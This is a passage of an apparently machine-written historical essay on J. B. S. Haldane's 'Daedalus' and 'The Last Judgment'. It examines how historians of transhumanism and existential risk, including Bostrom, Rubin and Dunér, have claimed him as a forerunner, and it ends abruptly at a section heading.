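# J. B. S. Haldane in histories of transhumanism and existential risk

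## What Haldane wrote in "Daedalus"

J. B. S. Haldane (1892–1964) was a British biologist who, alongside R. A. Fisher and Sewall Wright, founded mathematical population genetics, the study of how genes spread or die out in populations. On 4 February 1923, when he was reader in biochemistry at Cambridge, he read a paper on the future of science to the Heretics, a university debating society. A London firm published it that November as a 93-page book, *Daedalus or Science and the Future*. In it Haldane imagined a world where most babies grow outside the womb and people direct their own heredity.

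Several histories of transhumanism begin with this book. Transhumanism is the view that people should be free to use technology to extend their lives and improve their bodies and minds beyond present human limits. Historians of existential risk, meaning the risk of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's future potential, also claim Haldane as a forerunner, because he warned about science and machines in the same lecture. Critics say such histories overlook his eugenics. Eugenics is the attempt to improve a population's heredity by influencing who has children, whether by force, pressure or choice. Haldane wrote of "the eugenist" in 1923 but used neither of the other two terms. Judging these accounts therefore depends largely on exactly what he wrote and, in the most quoted pages, on whether he or an invented character is speaking.

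### The lecture and the book

Haldane, the son of an Oxford physiologist, took his degree in classics, fought in the First World War and then taught physiology at New College, Oxford. According to *Eugenics and the Genetics Society*, he became best known for the mathematical work in biochemistry, genetics and evolution that he did after leaving Oxford, first at Cambridge and later at University College London. He was also among Britain's most successful popular writers on science. He was a Communist from the late 1930s, well after he wrote "Daedalus", where he called Marx's remedy for industrial injustice "somewhat artificial". He spent his last years in India.

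Max Saunders, in *Post-War Imagination and the Narrative of (Future) History*, traces "Daedalus" to C. K. Ogden, who was president of the Heretics and an adviser to the publishers Kegan Paul. Ogden invited the paper, liked it, and arranged for Kegan Paul to print it. The book's success led the publishers to launch a series nobody had planned, "To-day and To-morrow", with "Daedalus" as its first volume. According to the University of Cambridge's *Imagined Futures*, the series had grown to 110 books by 1931, each predicting the future of a particular topic. Bertrand Russell's reply to Haldane was an early volume.

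Writers disagree about whether to date "Daedalus" to 1923, when it was first published, or 1924, when it came out in America. The list of impressions in a later London printing of Haldane's *Daedalus or Science and the Future* (1923) dates the first edition to November 1923 and the second impression to March 1924. The New York edition, *Daedalus; or, Science and the Future* (1924), appeared in April 1924 with a copyright notice for that year. Pinteric (2025), in *The Idea of Ectogenesis in Daedalus; or Science and The Future*, dates the book to 1924 and cites the New York edition.

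The usual figure for first-year sales is about 15,000 copies. The printing lists don't include the number of copies, but they show steady demand, with four London impressions and six New York printings by the end of 1924.

Haldane wrote in the preface that he had "slightly expanded certain parts" since the reading. He did not mark which parts, so the printed text is only an approximate record of what the Heretics heard.

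### From physics to biology

After a few pages on the case against science, Haldane turned to where research was heading and contrasted his view with that of H. G. Wells, whom he considered a generation behind the times. When Wells formed his scientific ideas, flying and radio were scientific problems, and interest centred on physics and chemistry. By 1923 flying and radio had become commercial problems, and Haldane believed the centre of interest had moved to biology. He thought it might have moved again a generation later.

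Haldane expected physics to keep advancing. He thought that light would cost a fiftieth as much within fifty years, that cities would no longer have night, and that only the speed of light would limit communication. But he thought that in the long run applied physics could do no more than remove such limits of time and distance. People would "possess more, travel more, and communicate more", with the same bodies as before.

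His best-known forecast outside biology concerns energy. He reckoned that coal and oil would last a matter of centuries and that wind and sunlight would have to replace them. Because both are intermittent, their energy would need to be stored. He suggested that in four hundred years rows of metal windmills would cover England and feed electric mains. In windy weather, surplus current would split water into hydrogen and oxygen, which power stations would liquefy and keep in huge insulated tanks underground. In calm weather, they would recombine the gases to generate electricity. He noted that liquid hydrogen gives about three times as much heat as petrol by weight but only a third as much by volume. He doubted that "induced radio-activity" would ever be profitable, and so did not foresee nuclear power.

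Haldane was interested in chemistry mainly for its effects on the body. Only two substances valued for such effects, caffeine and nicotine, had come into universal use in Europe in historical times, and he saw no reason why others should not follow. His example was acid sodium phosphate, which he thought might become as ordinary a drink as tea. A German physiologist had reported that about seven grams of it raised a man's capacity for prolonged muscular work by some 20 per cent. Haldane also predicted that chemists or microbes would turn cellulose, the woody part of plants, into sugar, and that within about 120 years factories would be making a complete diet. Farming would then be a luxury and everyone would live in towns, a prospect he said he did not regret.

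### Biological inventions

Before making any forecasts in biology, Haldane discussed past biological inventions, a concept the rest of the book relies on. He defined a biological invention as "the establishment of a new relationship" between humans and other animals or plants, or between different human beings, provided that the relationship belongs mainly to biology rather than to physics, psychology or ethics. Under this definition, living on the milk of another species is a biological invention, while a milking machine is engineering.

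Haldane counted six biological inventions so far. Four came before recorded history: taming animals, cultivating plants, using fungi to make alcohol, and one he declined to name. He said this last one had changed the course of sexual selection by fixing men's attention on women's faces and breasts, so he presumably meant face-to-face intercourse. He added that "certain races" had yet to make it. The two modern inventions were contraception and the killing of bacteria.

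Haldane then contrasted these with inventions in physics and chemistry. He wrote that people had greeted every great physical invention, from fire to flight, as an insult to some god, whereas biological inventions provoked disgust. Almost any of them, he argued, would seem indecent and unnatural to an observer from a people that had never heard of it.

Haldane wrote that the biological invention "tends to begin as a perversion and end as a ritual", and his main example is the milking of a cow. Milk ought to be an intimate bond between a mother and her young, but a milkmaid draws it off with her fingers, and humans drink it, cook it, or let it rot into cheese. Haldane suggested that people could see how strange this is by imagining drinking any of the cow's other secretions. Yet nobody in England found milking disgusting, and it had become so customary that departures from it, such as milking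 a cow by electricity, now seemed slightly improper. Beer, which people make by a process of corruption, had acquired similar customs, so that drinking it from a teacup seemed wrong.

Haldane used the rule to prepare his listeners for what followed, asking them to excuse whatever might seem "improbable or indecent". If people once felt about drinking milk as they now feel about some new way of making babies, the feeling is poor evidence against the new way. The argument is fair as far as it goes, but his list includes only practices that became accepted. It leaves out any that people continued to find perverse, so the six cases show that disgust can fade, but not how often it does or whether it should. Of the six, only contraception was still openly disputed in 1923, and Haldane conceded that no one could discuss it without bringing in religion.

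Haldane took his title from the same contrast. Prometheus, who stole fire from the gods and suffered for it, stands for the physical or chemical inventor. Haldane preferred Daedalus, the craftsman of Greek myth who devised the means for the queen of Crete to mate with a bull. Their offspring was the Minotaur, which Haldane called Daedalus's "only recorded success in experimental genetics". He wrote that this was the most monstrous act in all human legend, yet the gods did not punish Daedalus, though other people held him in lasting horror. Haldane therefore considered him the first modern man, and the first to show that a scientist "is not concerned with gods".

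Pinteric reads the myth in the usual way, as a warning against overreaching. Daedalus makes wings, and his son Icarus flies too near the sun and dies. This is a sound reading of the myth, but it fits the book oddly because Haldane mentions Icarus in only one sentence. He remarks there that the death must have hardly troubled Daedalus, who had already been banished for murdering his nephew.

### The undergraduate's essay

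Haldane presented his biological forecasts in a story, as extracts from an essay that "a rather stupid undergraduate" at Cambridge would read aloud to his supervisor 150 years later, in about 2073. The essay is about the influence of biology on the history of the twentieth century. It starts with the eugenics movement and the conquest of infectious disease, then turns to the two inventions that matter most to the plot.

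The first is *Porphyrococcus fixator*, a purple alga that a scientist called Selkovski produces in 1940. It takes nitrogen from the air and enriches the soil, doing in four days what a crop of vetches does in a year. Wheat yields double where lack of nitrogen had limited growth. Food prices collapse and farming countries go bankrupt, which helps to cause what the student calls "the disastrous events of 1943 and 1944". In 1942 a strain escapes into the sea. The surface of the tropical Atlantic sets to a jelly for two months, and Europe's weather suffers. Some of the plankton then evolve a way to digest the alga, and fish multiply until they are everyone's staple food. The sea stays purple permanently, and the student finds it curious that it was ever blue.

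The second invention is ectogenesis, Haldane's word for growing a human embryo to birth outside the body. The student leads up to it with experiments, some real and some fictional. Walter Heape really had moved rabbit embryos from one female to another, and a biologist named Brachet had kept rabbit embryos growing in serum for some days in 1913. Haldane also gave himself a fictional experiment, set in 1925, two years after the lecture, in which he grows rat embryos for ten days but gets no further. In the story, a colleague succeeds with a pig in 1940.

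In 1951 the scientists Dupont and Schwarz produce the first ectogenetic child. They take an ovary from a woman who has been in an aeroplane accident, keep it alive in fluid for five years, and fertilise its eggs. Feeding the embryo is harder, and they don't solve the problem until the fourth year. By the student's day the method is routine. An ovary lasts up to twenty years and yields an egg a month, and nine in ten eggs can be fertilised and grown for nine months.

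France adopts ectogenesis first, and by 1968 it is producing 60,000 children a year this way. Birth rates have already fallen below death rates in most of the industrial world, which strengthens the case for ectogenesis. Opposition is fiercer elsewhere, and in 1960 the Pope and the Caliph both pronounce against it. By 2073 it is universal, and in England less than 30 per cent of children are "born of woman". Only a small proportion of men and women are chosen as parents of the next generation. The student is not wholly pleased with the results. He grants that the old family life had much to commend it, and mentions that doctors now induce lactation in women by injection to preserve something of it.

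Half of Haldane's forecast came true, later than he predicted, when the first child conceived outside the body was born in 1978. The other half, gestation outside the body, has not yet come true. In 2017 a team in Philadelphia kept extremely premature lambs alive for up to four weeks in a fluid-filled "biobag", but *Ectogenesis, gestational preferences and the social coercion argument* distinguishes this from full ectogenesis, which is development from conception to birth outside the body. According to Pinteric, nobody had achieved full ectogenesis in humans or animals as of 2025.

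### Who is speaking

The student's essay fills pages 57 to 68, about an eighth of the book. In the London first edition, the whole essay is inside one pair of quotation marks. In the Project Gutenberg text of the New York edition, the quotation marks close after the first sentence and open again only near the end, so a reader who starts in the middle can easily mistake the student's words for Haldane's own.

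Scholars still attribute the imagined student's claims to Haldane. Pinteric describes most of the book as the student's essay but credits Haldane with the claims in it, including the claim that civilisation would have collapsed without ectogenesis. The University of Birmingham's *Ectogenesis* quotes the "born of woman" passage and correctly attributes it to the student.

The dates, the French figures and the verdict that the gains outweigh the losses are the student's. They show what Haldane thought worth imagining, though he called the student stupid. Pinteric reports the biographer Samanth Subramanian's view that using the student let Haldane make predictions while avoiding their ethical implications. It gave him some cover, but on page 68 he addressed the main point in his own voice, writing that ectogenesis seemed "neither impossible nor improbable". Once reproduction was separate from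 sexual love, he wrote, "mankind will be free in an altogether new sense". He thought selective breeding might one day change a nation's character as fast as its institutions, and that applying to humans the methods already used on animals was probably only a question of time.

Haldane, again in his own voice, also raised a possibility that the student never mentions, "the direct improvement of the individual". Researchers already knew that small changes in the thyroid and sex glands could alter character. With more knowledge, he wrote, people might control their passions by something more direct than "fasting and flagellation", stir the imagination with a drug less harmful than alcohol, and treat "perverted instincts" with physiology instead of prison. He expected the new drugs to bring new vices. He hoped chemists would isolate the ovarian substance whose loss brings on the menopause, and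 so prolong women's youth. He expected people still to die, but with disease gone, death would come "like sleep" at the end of a completed life.

Haldane also expressed doubts in his own comments. He called the forecasts a selection from his dreams, and added, "Perhaps they are bad dreams." He confessed to being "Victorian enough in my sympathies" to hope that family life might survive. He thought ectogenesis would be "intolerable" alongside the existing relations between classes and sexes, but did not offer that as a reason to stop. He welcomed any development, however horrible, that left people to choose between moral progress and destruction, because he doubted that they would make the progress otherwise.

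## The case for Haldane as a founder of transhumanism

*A History of Transhumanist Thought* (2005), by Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, begins its account of the twentieth century with Haldane's "Daedalus". Bostrom first traces a long prehistory from Gilgamesh, the Sumerian king who went looking for immortality, through the alchemists and Francis Bacon to the Marquis de Condorcet, who in the 1790s thought medicine might lengthen human life without any fixed limit. He writes that Haldane's essay "became a bestseller and set off a chain reaction of future-oriented ...". Among these discussions he counts Bertrand Russell's "Icarus" (1924), *The World, the Flesh and the Devil* (1929) by the crystallographer J. D. Bernal, and the works of Olaf Stapledon, a philosopher and science fiction author. Bostrom later writes that *Man into Superman* (1972), by Robert Ettinger, who launched the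 idea of freezing the dead for future revival, continued "the tradition started by Haldane and Bernal".

Bostrom's account may be right, but it is worth checking because he was writing the history of his own movement. He and David Pearce had founded the World Transhumanist Association (WTA) in 1998, and the essay ends with its declaration of principles. He knew the movement of the 1990s first-hand but had no special knowledge of 1923. He writes that the founders wanted an academically respectable transhumanism, free of the "cultishness" that critics saw in earlier gatherings, and a distinguished geneticist would be a useful forebear for such a movement.

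### The paraphrase and the text

Bostrom summarizes Haldane's forecast as a richer society with abundant clean energy, in which ectogenesis would be commonplace and people would use genetics to become "taller, healthier, and smarter". The wealth, energy and ectogenesis are all in Haldane's book, but the three adjectives are harder to find. The words "taller" and "smarter" don't appear, and Haldane never mentions breeding for height or intelligence. The student's examples of what selection has achieved are more first-class music and fewer convictions for theft. Haldane's own examples, which he puts on imaginary election placards, are more musicians, more girls and a prehensile tail for the voters' great-grandchildren.

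"Healthier" is harder to judge. The student credits medicine, not genetics, with ending infectious disease, though he says the early eugenics movement prevented the transmission of a good deal of "syphilis, insanity, and the like".

The list in the paraphrase is Bostrom's, and it sounds more like what parents might want from a clinic in 2005 than like anything in "Daedalus". A generous reader could defend it, because the student also says that each generation advances startlingly "in any single respect", which would cover height and intelligence. But the paraphrase also obscures how the student's society improves its heredity, which is by letting only a small proportion of people become parents. Nobody in 1923 could edit a gene. When Bostrom reprinted the essay in 2011, he changed "projected" to "predicted" and "chain reaction" to "chain", among other slight edits, but kept the three adjectives.

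Bostrom's case is stronger when he quotes Haldane's remark that every biological invention first strikes people as a perversion, which he presents as an early comment on the "yuck factor". Later in the essay he discusses the bioethicist Leon Kass, who held that repugnance can express a wisdom that reason cannot fully articulate. Haldane had argued against that kind of appeal to disgust some seventy years before Kass made it, so he resembles later transhumanists in this argument as well as in his forecasts.

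The best case for Haldane rests on the similarity between "Daedalus" and the WTA's 1998 declaration. The declaration's first point is that humans will be able to redesign the human condition, including ageing, the limits of intellect, "unchosen psychology", suffering and confinement to Earth. Haldane hoped to prolong women's youth and to control the passions through physiology. He described science as man's gradual conquest of space and time, then of matter, then of his "own body and those of other living beings", and finally of the dark and evil elements in his own soul.

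Two important transhumanist ideas are missing from Haldane, however. He did not hope to postpone death beyond the end of a completed life, whereas longer life is central to transhumanism. He also proposed no equivalent to the declaration's moral right, for those who wish, to extend their own capacities, including reproductive ones. He did say that separating reproduction from sexual love would make mankind free in a new sense, but the student's England has a "rather stringent standard of selection", and the placards leave the choice of traits to the electorate.

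### Who answered Haldane

To say that a work set off a chain reaction is to claim that it influenced later works. Citations, letters or testimony can document that influence by showing that one author read and used another, but a likeness between two authors is not enough to establish it.

According to Rubin (2005), in *Daedalus and Icarus Revisited*, Russell was answering Haldane in a Fabian Society lecture series called "Is Civilization Decaying?", and he described "Daedalus" as an attractive picture of what science could do for human happiness. Russell expected science to keep serving whoever already held power. Haldane imagined voters choosing which traits to breed for, but Russell thought state officials, "presumably elderly medical men", would choose, and would probably breed a subservient population. He had the same worry about controlling behaviour with biochemistry, because he thought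 the people in charge would have no more sense than those who ran education in his own day. He thought science could probably make people kinder, but that only people who were already kind would use it for that purpose.

Bernal matters more to the case, because he agreed with Haldane. Hughes (2022), in *Artificial Womb*, quotes him as writing that life would start "as Mr. J. B. S. Haldane so convincingly predicts, in an ectogenetic factory". This documents Haldane's influence, but only on Bernal's account of how life would start. Bernal also imagined bodies rebuilt with machine parts and colonies in space, and he cannot have found either in "Daedalus". Haldane mentioned other planets only to say that people would certainly attempt "inter-planetary communication". Bernal's additions are at least as close to later transhumanism as anything in Haldane, so if the two men started a tradition,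 much of it came from Bernal.

James Hughes, a sociologist who became secretary of the WTA after 2001, makes a narrower claim than Bostrom's. He argues that Haldane's lecture began the first major modern discussion of artificial wombs, and cites several books from the "To-day and To-morrow" series as evidence. In *Lysistrata* (1925), Anthony Ludovici warned that artificial wombs would be part of a feminist agenda that would destroy Western civilisation. Dora Russell answered him the same year in *Hypatia*, defending birth control and ectogenesis as liberating for women. The sexologist Norman Haire wondered in *Hymen* (1927) about gestating humans in modified animals, and Vera Brittain rejected ectogenesis in *Halcyon* (1929) because she thought it would weaken the bond between parent and child. Hughes adds that most of Haldane's friends and interlocutors opposed ectogenesis, even those who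 shared his optimism about technology.

The link between Haldane and Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World* (1932) is weaker than it looks. Bostrom discusses the novel straight after his chain reaction but does not include it in the chain. Hughes does connect the novel to Haldane, writing that Huxley belonged to Haldane's circle, was horrified by the "Haldanian utopians" and made artificial wombs central to his dystopia. The acquaintance and the shared subject make influence likely, but Hughes cites no letter or remark in which Huxley mentions "Daedalus". Rubin says there is "little question" that Haldane influenced C. S. Lewis and Julian Huxley, whom he describes as two great British critics of progress. Rubin presumably meant Julian's brother Aldous, since Julian was an enthusiast for progress, but he offers no evidence either. Aldous Huxley also had the idea of artificial wombs before Haldane's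 lecture, since a character in his novel *Crome Yellow* (1921) foresees state incubators, with rows of bottles in place of pregnancy.

### What Haldane owed to Wells

Condorcet wrote about human lives lengthening indefinitely, one of the fundamental ideas of transhumanism, before Haldane, as Bostrom notes in his account of the movement's prehistory. Popular reference works sometimes go further than Bostrom and wrongly say that Haldane was the first to advance these fundamental ideas.

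Haldane's nearest predecessor was H. G. Wells, as Haldane openly acknowledged when he wrote that the very mention of the future suggested Wells. He teased Wells for being "singularly modest" as a serious prophet. Two decades earlier, in *Anticipations*, Wells had offered the personal opinion that there would be aircraft fit for use in war by 1950, and had expected ridicule for it. Haldane promised to make no prophecies rasher than that. This joke and his complaint that Wells was a generation out of date show how closely he was measuring himself against Wells. He seems to have adopted Wells's genre, the scientific forecast for a general audience, and shifted its focus from physics to biology.

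Bostrom wrongly places Wells after Haldane, in a sentence that pairs Wells with Stapledon as authors who got people thinking about future human evolution. Wells had been doing that since *The Time Machine* in 1895. He later treated Haldane as an ally. Dunér (2025), in *Julian Huxley, Evolutionism and the History of Transhumanism*, reports that in 1944 Wells grouped himself with Haldane and Julian Huxley as "extreme revolutionaries" who thought the existing political parties were fifty years behind the times.

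### Ettinger and the Extropians

There is little evidence that the people who built the transhumanist movement had read Haldane, or even someone who had read him. One would expect such a link if he had founded transhumanism.

Bostrom cites *Man into Superman* when he says that Ettinger continued Haldane's tradition, but he points to nothing in it that Ettinger took from Haldane, so his evidence shows only a resemblance between the two. Ettinger's own list of ancestors, as Dunér summarises it, began with Gilgamesh, passed over various eastern sages, included Nietzsche and ended with Ettinger himself. Ettinger had little patience with the British futurists of the previous generation. He found Stapledon old-fashioned and said Wells was serving "a very thin soup" on superhuman potential.

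The next generation gathered around *Extropy*, a magazine that Max More and Tom Morrow started in 1988. They coined its title as a metaphorical opposite of entropy. Four years later they founded the Extropy Institute, whose mailing list introduced many people to transhumanism. Dunér has gone through the early issues and found that in 1991 More published a list of futuristic new words that included "ectogenesis". More did not name Haldane, who had coined the word. He credited Julian Huxley with "transhuman", which Huxley had not coined, and himself with "transhumanism". A few issues later, Huxley's name no longer appeared either.

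The Extropians may well have absorbed some of Haldane's ideas at second or third hand. More's list of recommended books in 1990 included *Infinite in All Directions* (1988) by the physicist Freeman Dyson, who acknowledged the influence of Haldane, Bernal, Stapledon and Wells. *Extropy* was also subtitled "Vaccine for Future Shock", after Alvin Toffler's bestseller, and Dunér counts Haldane among Toffler's influences.

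Their silence about Haldane is not strong evidence that they had never heard of him, because, as Dunér points out, they saw themselves as unprecedented and were not much inclined to look back. But a movement's early literature usually mentions its founders. Haldane looks more like an adopted ancestor, an earlier author whom a movement claims after it has formed, since *Extropy* was already seventeen years old when Bostrom began his account of the twentieth century with him.

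### The word "transhumanism"

A dating error once made the case for Haldane look stronger than it was. In 2005 Bostrom wrote that Julian Huxley appeared to have been the first to use the word "transhumanism", in *Religion Without Revelation* (1927), and quoted a passage in which Huxley says that humanity can transcend itself and needs a name for this new belief. Bostrom's footnote cites Hughes's *Citizen Cyborg* (2004) as the source of the quotation. The passage comes from Huxley's *New Bottles for New Wine* (1957). Bostrom corrected the book and year in the 2011 reprint and removed the reference to Hughes.

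Hughes's own institute, the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), already had the right decade in December 2008, when its *OED adds "transhumanism"* put Huxley's coinage only fifty years in the past. But the wrong date had spread by then. According to the French study *Aux origines du mot transhumanisme* (2016), it appears in several standard academic articles as well as online.

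The word "transhumanism" is older than 1957. Dunér found that Huxley sketched an idea he called "Transhumanism" in February 1951 and used the sketch in a public lecture that year. In 2015 Peter Harrison and Joseph Wolyniak traced the word to the Canadian essayist W. D. Lighthall, who used it in 1940. They suggested that Huxley, who wanted a better name for what he had been calling evolutionary humanism, might have read it in Lighthall's work. Lighthall was writing about "Paul's Transhumanism", a New Testament idea. The Christian Transhumanist Association's *WD Lighthall* adds, in its notes on their paper, that he apparently got the word from Dante.

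Huxley adopted the word "transhumanism" 28 years after Haldane's "Daedalus" lecture, for a philosophy of his own. The date matters because the two men knew each other well enough to publish a textbook together, *Animal Biology*, in 1927. If Huxley had also coined "transhumanism" that year, only four years after "Daedalus", it would be natural to see the word as a label for Haldane's ideas.

### How other historians rank him

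Academic historians disagree about Haldane's rank, and several give more weight to Julian Huxley. In Dunér's survey of their work, Hava Tirosh-Samuelson's view is closest to Bostrom's. She calls Haldane, Bernal and Huxley the three "prophets of transhumanism" because they voiced ideas in the 1920s that later became prominent in the movement. Elise Bohan discusses Haldane and Bernal but leaves Huxley out because she thinks he contributed little beyond the word "transhumanism". She dates true transhumanism to the 1980s. The sociologist James Michael MacFarlane likewise finds no explicit transhumanist programme before the last decades of the twentieth century, and he notes that transhumanist authors strategically invoke much older names when they tell their own history.

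Dunér argues for Huxley as the founder, saying that transhumanism began as his vision of humanity taking charge of its own evolution and that a wider group came to share it from the 1970s onwards. Dunér's book is a study of Huxley, so it naturally puts him at the centre, but it does show that Huxley spent decades turning the idea into a worldview and promoting it under its present name. Haldane never did anything comparable for "transhumanism". The case for him has to rest on his publishing some of the ideas early and provoking others to discuss them.

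### A less hopeful Haldane

Bostrom describes "Daedalus" entirely in terms of benefits, then says that Russell took "a more pessimistic view". Charles Rubin, a political scientist, published a very different reading, also in spring 2005. He thinks it is a mistake to see Haldane simply as an advocate of progress and Russell as the sceptic. On his reading, Haldane did not expect anyone alive in 1923 to see the future as an improvement. A visitor from the past would see horrifying changes, and a generation that accepted them as complacently as the student does.

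Rubin traces this to Haldane's view of morals. If each great invention changes what people think is right, there is no fixed standard by which to call the result progress. He concludes that Haldane in effect turned "might makes right" into the hallmark of moral progress. He says Russell differed mainly in thinking that human instincts would outlast any change in outlook. Both men hoped for a world government. Haldane thought the threat of destruction might drive people to moral progress. Russell expected world order to come, if at all, through a global tyranny, and ended by wondering whether the collapse of civilisation might be preferable.

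The book supports Rubin's description of its mood. Haldane wrote that the prospect was "only hopeful if mankind can adjust its morality to its powers", and that no beliefs, values or institutions were safe. Bostrom leaves this out. Still, Russell was gloomier than Haldane, so Bostrom's comparison is correct but incomplete.

The charge that Haldane's argument amounts to "might makes right" is less convincing. He also wrote that applied science magnifies injustices until ordinary people find them intolerable and end them, which assumes that people can recognise injustice. Rubin regards this passage as a failed attempt to soften the argument. It may well be inconsistent with Haldane's statements elsewhere that morals are provisional, but it is hard to reconcile with the view that he had given up on moral standards altogether.

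Rubin is critical of transhumanism, yet he attributes its central hope to Haldane more readily than some of its own historians do. He thinks Haldane wanted his readers to believe in "self-directed evolution" and to put their faith in a "post-human future".

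## Haldane in histories of existential risk and AI safety

The case for Haldane as a forerunner of existential-risk research rests mainly on the beginning and end of "Daedalus", where he asked whether science might destroy humanity, and on "The Last Judgment", his 1927 story about the end of the Earth. The case for him as a founder of transhumanism rests on other passages.

### The warnings in "Daedalus"

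Haldane opened the lecture with two memories from the years of the First World War. One was of a battle in 1915. Great masses of black and yellow smoke tore up the ground while a few human figures dwindled in the middle distance, and he wondered whether the smoke was the real protagonist and the men its servants. He added that a spectator three years later would probably also have seen men running in terror from "gigantic steel slugs" (tanks).

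The other memory was of three guests at a dance in India looking at a bright new star. The most popular theory was a collision in space. Haldane suggested that it might instead have been the last judgement of an inhabited world, or "a too successful experiment" with radioactivity by its inhabitants, and that these might be the same event. He was imagining scientists accidentally destroying their own planet 22 years before Hiroshima. Wells's novel *The World Set Free* (1914) had already connected atomic energy with catastrophe, and Beard and Bronson (2023), in *A Brief History of Existential Risk*, credit it, with some hesitation, as the first to do so.

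Haldane then asked whether science had released a demon that might at any moment hurl mankind into the void. He found an idea from the Victorian novelist Samuel Butler "even more horrible". Butler had imagined people becoming parasites on their machines, which would take over human activities one by one and finally oust humanity from control of the planet. He put forward the idea in "Darwin Among the Machines" (1863) and reused it in his novel *Erewhon*. Beard and Bronson call it the first mention of self-improving machines causing human extinction.

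This is the passage in "Daedalus" closest to the concerns of AI safety, but Haldane barely developed it. He said that a survey of current science might throw some light on the question, but his survey passed quickly through physics and chemistry to biology, and he never returned to whether machines might replace people. The documented influence here is Butler's on Haldane. Later writers on machines could find Butler without going through Haldane. Alan Turing referred directly to *Erewhon* in a 1951 talk, when he said we should expect machines to take control at some stage.

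Haldane thought a sufficiently universal protest could still stop scientific research, but he did not expect one. Capitalists would protect scientists because their work was profitable, rival nations would not give up the advantages of research, and the Labour Party officially supported it. Even a worldwide collapse of civilisation would probably only "postpone the problem for a few thousand years". Today, people who doubt that governments will halt AI development make a similar argument about competition between companies and states.

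Near the end of the lecture, Haldane considered the objection that man armed with science is like a baby with a box of matches. He answered that the destructiveness of modern war had already pushed nations towards international government, which centuries of idealism had failed to do. Another world war or two, he thought, might convert the majority to the idea. If such a war made world organisation impossible, he thought mankind would probably have to wait a couple of thousand years for another chance, a delay that was negligible to a geologist.

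Most of the disasters Haldane discussed were therefore delays. He wrote only in the closing pages that we cannot tell whether man "will survive his ascensions of power". He thereby admitted that science might end in extinction, but did not estimate the chance or propose a way to reduce it.

### "The Last Judgment"

Haldane developed the idea of a last judgement into a full story four years later. In April 1927 The Star, a New Zealand newspaper, reported that he had written a fantasy about the Earth's end for *Harper's Magazine*. "The Last Judgment" then appeared that December as the closing essay of his collection *Possible Worlds and Other Essays* (Haldane, 1927).

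The essay begins by surveying natural dangers. The sun might split in two or explode, as other stars had done. A comet might hit the Earth, or a passing body might drag it out of its orbit. Haldane judged the likelihood of these events from the past. Nothing more than a few miles across had fallen on the continents for a few hundred million years, and the planets' nearly circular orbits showed that nothing had disturbed them much. He put the odds against such a disturbance in the next million years at more than a thousand to one. Researchers still use the geological record in this way to limit their estimates of natural risks.

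He thought the moon was a more certain threat. The moon raises tides, and their friction slows the Earth's rotation and pushes the moon slowly outwards. Without human interference, the day would take 50 billion years to become as long as the month. In Haldane's story, people speed this up when they run out of coal and use the tides for power, which takes energy from the Earth's spin. Within a million years they have increased the braking fiftyfold. By about the year 18 million, the day and the month each last 48 of our days. People go on using the tides raised by the sun, so the Earth slows further. It now turns more slowly than the moon goes round it, which reverses the tides' effect on the moon, and the moon begins to fall back towards the Earth.

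The narrator, broadcasting to infants on Venus some forty million years from now, explains why nobody on Earth prevented the moon's fall. By the year five million, people lived for three thousand years, felt almost no pain, and devoted themselves to art, music and one another. They had stopped their own evolution and largely finished with science. When they learned that the moon would come down within a few million years, most of them regarded the death of their species "with less aversion than their own". The narrator recalls that earlier peoples had burned their coal in the same spirit, even as they saw it running out. Eventually the moon breaks up into white-hot lava and dust. Its fragments bury the tropics, the sea boils, and apparently everyone on Earth dies.

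A few hundred thousand people had chosen otherwise. After 284 failed expeditions, one crew survived on Venus long enough to send back precise reports of its heat and lack of oxygen. The dissidents then bred themselves for those conditions, selecting parents in each generation and letting anyone who was unwilling withdraw. In ten thousand years they produced people who could live at a tenth of the Earth's oxygen pressure. They sent 1,734 ships, of which 11 landed safely, and used specially made bacteria to exterminate the life already on Venus.

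Their descendants have lost pride, pity and personal preference in mating. They have gained a sense that picks up radio waves, which the community uses to speak to them whether they are awake or asleep, and they cannot shut it out. The crew of the last ship from Earth could no longer have fertile offspring with the descendants, who therefore used the crew for experiments.

The Venusians now plan to settle Jupiter. Because its gravity is more than twice the Earth's, they are breeding a thick-boned people a tenth of their own height. They spin each generation in centrifuges, which kill the less suitable. They hope to reach other stars after the outer planets, and ideally their heirs will control all the matter in the galaxy that can support life. If they even roughly achieve this, the narrator says, the end of the Earth will have been "an episode of entirely negligible importance".

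In an epilogue, writing as himself, Haldane called Venus's society "a monstrous ant-heap" and said that his own ideal lay somewhere between that and the Earth's pursuit of individual happiness. But in his last paragraph he leaned towards Venus, writing that humanity would either prove that its destiny is in eternity and infinity, and that the individual's value is "negligible in comparison with that destiny", or perish with all its works. He also wrote that the average person's highest duty was to assist people who create new ideas. So although the centrifuges are part of the narrator's account, Haldane partly shared the narrator's low regard for the individual.

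### Adams, Stapledon and Lewis

The historian of science Mark Adams argued in 2000 that "The Last Judgment" reveals more about Haldane than "Daedalus" does, although scholars had largely ignored it. Adams sees it as Wells's kind of futurism updated with the new biology, and as a lifelong creed that unified Haldane's research, politics and popular writing.

Haldane's later work gives this some support. At a London symposium in 1962, two years before his death, he suggested that people with grasping feet would do well in low gravity and that short-legged or four-footed people would suit high gravity, much like the stumpy colonists he had imagined for Jupiter 35 years earlier. "Creed" may be too strong a word for a story whose main society he called monstrous. The lasting part seems to have been the belief that humanity should direct its own evolution and leave the Earth, rather than any particular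 picture of how it should live.

The essay also looks like a source for Olaf Stapledon's *Last and First Men* (1930), a fictional history of humanity over two billion years. The Fifth Men learn that the moon will fall and break up, so they move to Venus, destroy the native life there, and adapt their descendants to the planet. A later species of dwarfs is made for Neptune's heavy gravity. Haldane had published this whole sequence three years earlier, and the overlap is unlikely to be a coincidence, although two writers might independently think of falling moons and voyages to Venus.

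Stapledon changed the moral of the story, however. His Fifth Men prepare for the disaster together instead of leaving it to a few dissidents, and they admire the life of the race as a music composed of "innumerable personal lives". That gives individuals a dignity they lack on Haldane's Venus. Judging from the two texts, Stapledon very probably drew on Haldane, though similar plots are weaker evidence than a letter or notebook would be.

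C. S. Lewis told a correspondent in 1938 that Stapledon's *Last and First Men* and an essay in Haldane's *Possible Worlds* had spurred him to write his novel *Out of the Silent Planet*. He thought their outlook desperately immoral and gave it to his villain Weston, a physicist who wants humanity to spread from world to world at the expense of whoever lives there. Rubin's claim that Haldane influenced Lewis is therefore right and documented, but the influence came through *Possible Worlds*, which Lewis was attacking.

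### Moynihan's case for a pioneer

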